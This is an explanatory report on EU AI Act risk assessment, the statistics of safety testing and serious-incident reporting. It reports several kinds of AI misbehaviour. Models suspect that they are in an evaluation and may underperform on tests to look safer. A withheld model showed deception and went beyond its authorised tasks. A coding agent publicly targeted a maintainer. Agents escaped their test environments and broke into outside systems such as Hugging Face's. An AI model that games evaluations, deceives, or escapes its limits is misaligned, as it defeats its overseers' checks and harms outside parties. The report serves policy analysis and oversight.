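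The rule saves work where a new model is plainly weaker than one the provider already understands. But the first condition for reference models is weak, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. The benchmark condition is also weak, because a low score counts as a sign of safety even though the test may have failed to bring out a dangerous skill the model has.

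### What 300 passed tests can prove

Suppose a company asks a model 300 times to help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. If the model would comply with a share p of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing 300 refusals is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the model complied with about 1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model complies with no more than about 1% of them. That rate would allow about 10,000 failures in a million requests, though the true number could be zero.

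| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

As a rule of thumb, if no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. A provider that wants to rule out more than one failure in a million uses therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. Automated tests can run that many trials on a language model, though someone still has to check that the grading software is reliable. This is harder for a hospital alarm, because each trial needs a patient's record.

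The calculation also favors the company by treating the 300 requests as independent trials. If they were ten requests, each reworded thirty times, the model's answers to the rewordings might be nearly identical. In the worst case, the company has run only ten independent trials, and the plausible failure rate rises to 26%. The test requests must also resemble real ones, because refusals in English are weak evidence of how the model responds in Estonian.

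Attackers need only one success. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one useful answer. Someone who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

Small tests are still useful. If a model fails 30 of 300 trials, the provider knows the model has a serious problem. A small test is much better at finding common failures than at ruling out rare ones, so it is a better basis for requiring an analysis than for waiving one.

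### Models that suspect a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, casts doubt on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in its test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

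If the same share applied to the 300 trials above, the model would have suspected a test in 288 of them. A sceptic could discard those and count only the other 12. With no failures in 12 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22%, compared with 1% for the full 300.

That is the most pessimistic reading. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. The 96% figure measures suspicion, so it doesn't show how often the model was deceptive. But the provider can't assume that suspicion has no effect on behavior, because the tests that would normally settle this are the ones in doubt.

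The case for waiving a full analysis based on test results is weaker when a model may perform below its ability on tests. Under the "similarly safe or safer" rule, a model that did so on a hacking benchmark would look less capable and therefore safer. The provider would also have trouble finding how the model's tendencies differ from those of the model it is compared with, because it finds such differences largely through tests.

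A provider can reduce the problem by building tests from recordings of real work. It can also compare how the model behaves when it mentions a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, and check the model's behaviour again after release. Until such checks show that suspecting a test makes little difference to the model's behaviour, the Code's requirement of a wide safety margin is a good reason not to rely on passed behaviour tests for an exemption. Failed tests keep most of their value, because if a model breaks the rules even when it suspects that someone is watching, there is little reason to expect it to behave better when it doesn't.

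In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed internal tests, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

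The decision meant giving up a planned product, which suggests that OpenAI takes at least some of its own results seriously. But OpenAI set the standards itself, and one shelved model can't show how often companies release models despite similar results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

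### What a provider must do after an incident

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after the sale for as long as it is in use. The monitoring must follow a plan that is part of the technical documentation.

The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows. That is three months before the rules apply to providers of recruitment programs.

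Article 73 adds a duty to report *serious incidents* to the national authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code sets deadlines for these reports. The table compares the latest permitted dates for a first report under the Code with those for high-risk systems.

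| Incident | High-risk system | General-purpose model under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's parameters | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

After reporting an incident with a high-risk system, the provider must investigate without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action. This assessment is narrower than a full risk analysis, but it can lead to one.

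Suppose an employer discovers in 2028 that the applicant-ranking program has been rejecting nearly everyone over 60 because it misreads an old date format. If this breaches EU law against age discrimination, the provider has at most 15 days to report it. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not change the program in a way that could hide the cause, for example by retraining the model. It then has to find out which other applicants the fault affected and update its risk analysis. If the repair is a substantial modification, the program also needs a new conformity assessment.

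#### The current guidance

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline, and took comments until 7 November. The guidance covers what makes an incident serious, how to judge whether the AI system caused it, and when a provider counts as aware of it. The Latvian central bank's page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the guidance as a draft. The reporting duty applies from the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

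The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the draft leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission adopted a reporting template for those models on 4 November 2025, which Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, links to the Code's commitment on serious incidents. Financial firms already report major computer incidents under another EU law, and the AI Act requires an additional report on their AI systems only when an incident involves fundamental rights.

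#### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. If a nurse notices just in time that an AI-guided pump is about to give ten times the right dose, nobody is hurt and Article 73 requires no report, even though the pump has the same fault as it would if the nurse had missed it.

Article 20 partly closes this gap. If a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes as soon as it learns of the risk and inform the authorities, even if no one has been harmed. However, this duty applies only if the provider concludes that an event revealed such a risk, and it may prefer to call the event a user's mistake. The Code goes further for general-purpose models, since a near miss can be a reason to repeat the full assessment.

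### Eight criteria and ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether criteria of this kind catch serious incidents. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from older rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. The criteria are for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, not whether the provider must do a full risk analysis, but both decisions depend on recognising serious incidents.

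1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because the system is military?
3. Did the model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its parameters leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these requires escalation even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Is there a recognised kind of harm, and is it at least "severe", level 4 on a scale of five?
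6. Does containing it take international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The team applied these questions to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed. "Escalate" means international coordination, "alert" means sharing information or offering support, and "discard" means no international response.

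| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage against several countries | Escalate |
| Users create masses of sexualised images of real people with Grok | Escalate |
| Researchers get into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
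| Police in India stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| An army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A linked network of websites seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

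#### What slipped through

Three incidents were discarded, each for a different reason. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Discarding it may be right, but investigators often can't tell early on whether AI contributed, and a strict first question could rule out an incident before anyone finds out. The military case fell under an exclusion that the criteria adopt from existing law. AI did not cause the school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so the alleged failure was in how the company responded to the warning.

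The criteria caught two incidents that they could easily have missed without the fourth criterion, which let the team assess many small harms together. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but a single image would score only level 2 or 3. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI, but one conversation rarely reveals severe harm.

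Neither incident reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding them up. The team escalated because it judged the combined harm to be severe, and another team could have reached the opposite conclusion with the same eight criteria.

Gomez and colleagues argue that current laws miss such cases more often than the criteria they propose. Under the AI Act, providers mostly have to report only after harm has occurred, and the reporting rules contain no method for grouping incidents. California's SB 53 sets clear figures for its worst cases, such as more than $1 billion in damage, but leaves a large gap below them. An EU regulation for financial firms takes a middle course, with thresholds that include 100,000 affected clients and a disruption of more than 24 hours. It also requires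 firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

The applicant-ranking program shows why grouping matters. If it unfairly rejects two older applicants at each of 200 employers, each employer sees only two CVs that seem weak. The provider alone could see all 400 similar rejections, but it has the least reason to look for them.

#### Harm without a clear beginning

Some harms continue at a low level without any event that a company could report. For these, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks already use for fraud. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report when a rate rises above a set limit. For example, if a chatbot had 700 million users and the share showing signs of crisis rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, that would mean 210,000 more people, even if no single conversation looked exceptional.

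The proposal would make slow deterioration visible, but a rule that responds to increases treats the existing rate of 0.07%, or 490,000 people, as normal. Regulators would therefore also need an absolute limit. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed definitions, developers will set their own baselines.

The study's evidence is limited. The team tested its own criteria, and two of the ten cases include the same propaganda network. All ten cases were already notable, so the test can't show how many harmless incidents the criteria would escalate. The study demonstrates specific gaps more convincingly than it measures how well the criteria work overall.

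### The agents that escaped during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had also reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations.

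The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A breach of the Act could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales.

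#### Does the Act cover a test?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". If this exclusion covers these incidents, the Act may not have required either company to assess the risk of the test beforehand. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about models that escape a testing environment, and several lawyers have argued that the exclusion means the Act does not apply to the tests.

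The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", and that an agent that attacks a live platform has plainly reached the real world. The companies could answer that the phrase refers to tests planned for outside the laboratory, not to an agent's escape.

In its other reply, the Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. That is hard to fit with the Act's definition, which requires a company to supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. The preamble offers some support, because it exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An attack that exposed users' data could affect their rights. Still, the preamble can't simply override the definition. The Commission intends to judge each incident separately.

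Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exclusion does cover escaped models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

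The companies have the stronger argument about the test itself, at least until the agent escapes, because the Act explicitly excludes testing before release. Lawmakers probably did not mean to exclude everything an escaped agent does afterwards. The sensible fix would be a narrow amendment that requires a risk analysis before any test in which a model with dangerous skills might reach outside systems, and leaves ordinary laboratory work exempt.

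Reporting raises the same problem. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the Hugging Face one.

The exclusion matters less for models already on sale. Both companies have signed the Code, under which a serious incident with a similar model can be a reason to repeat the full assessment. If a released model shares the weaknesses of the one that escaped, its provider may have to reassess it even if a court decides the test was exempt. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents.
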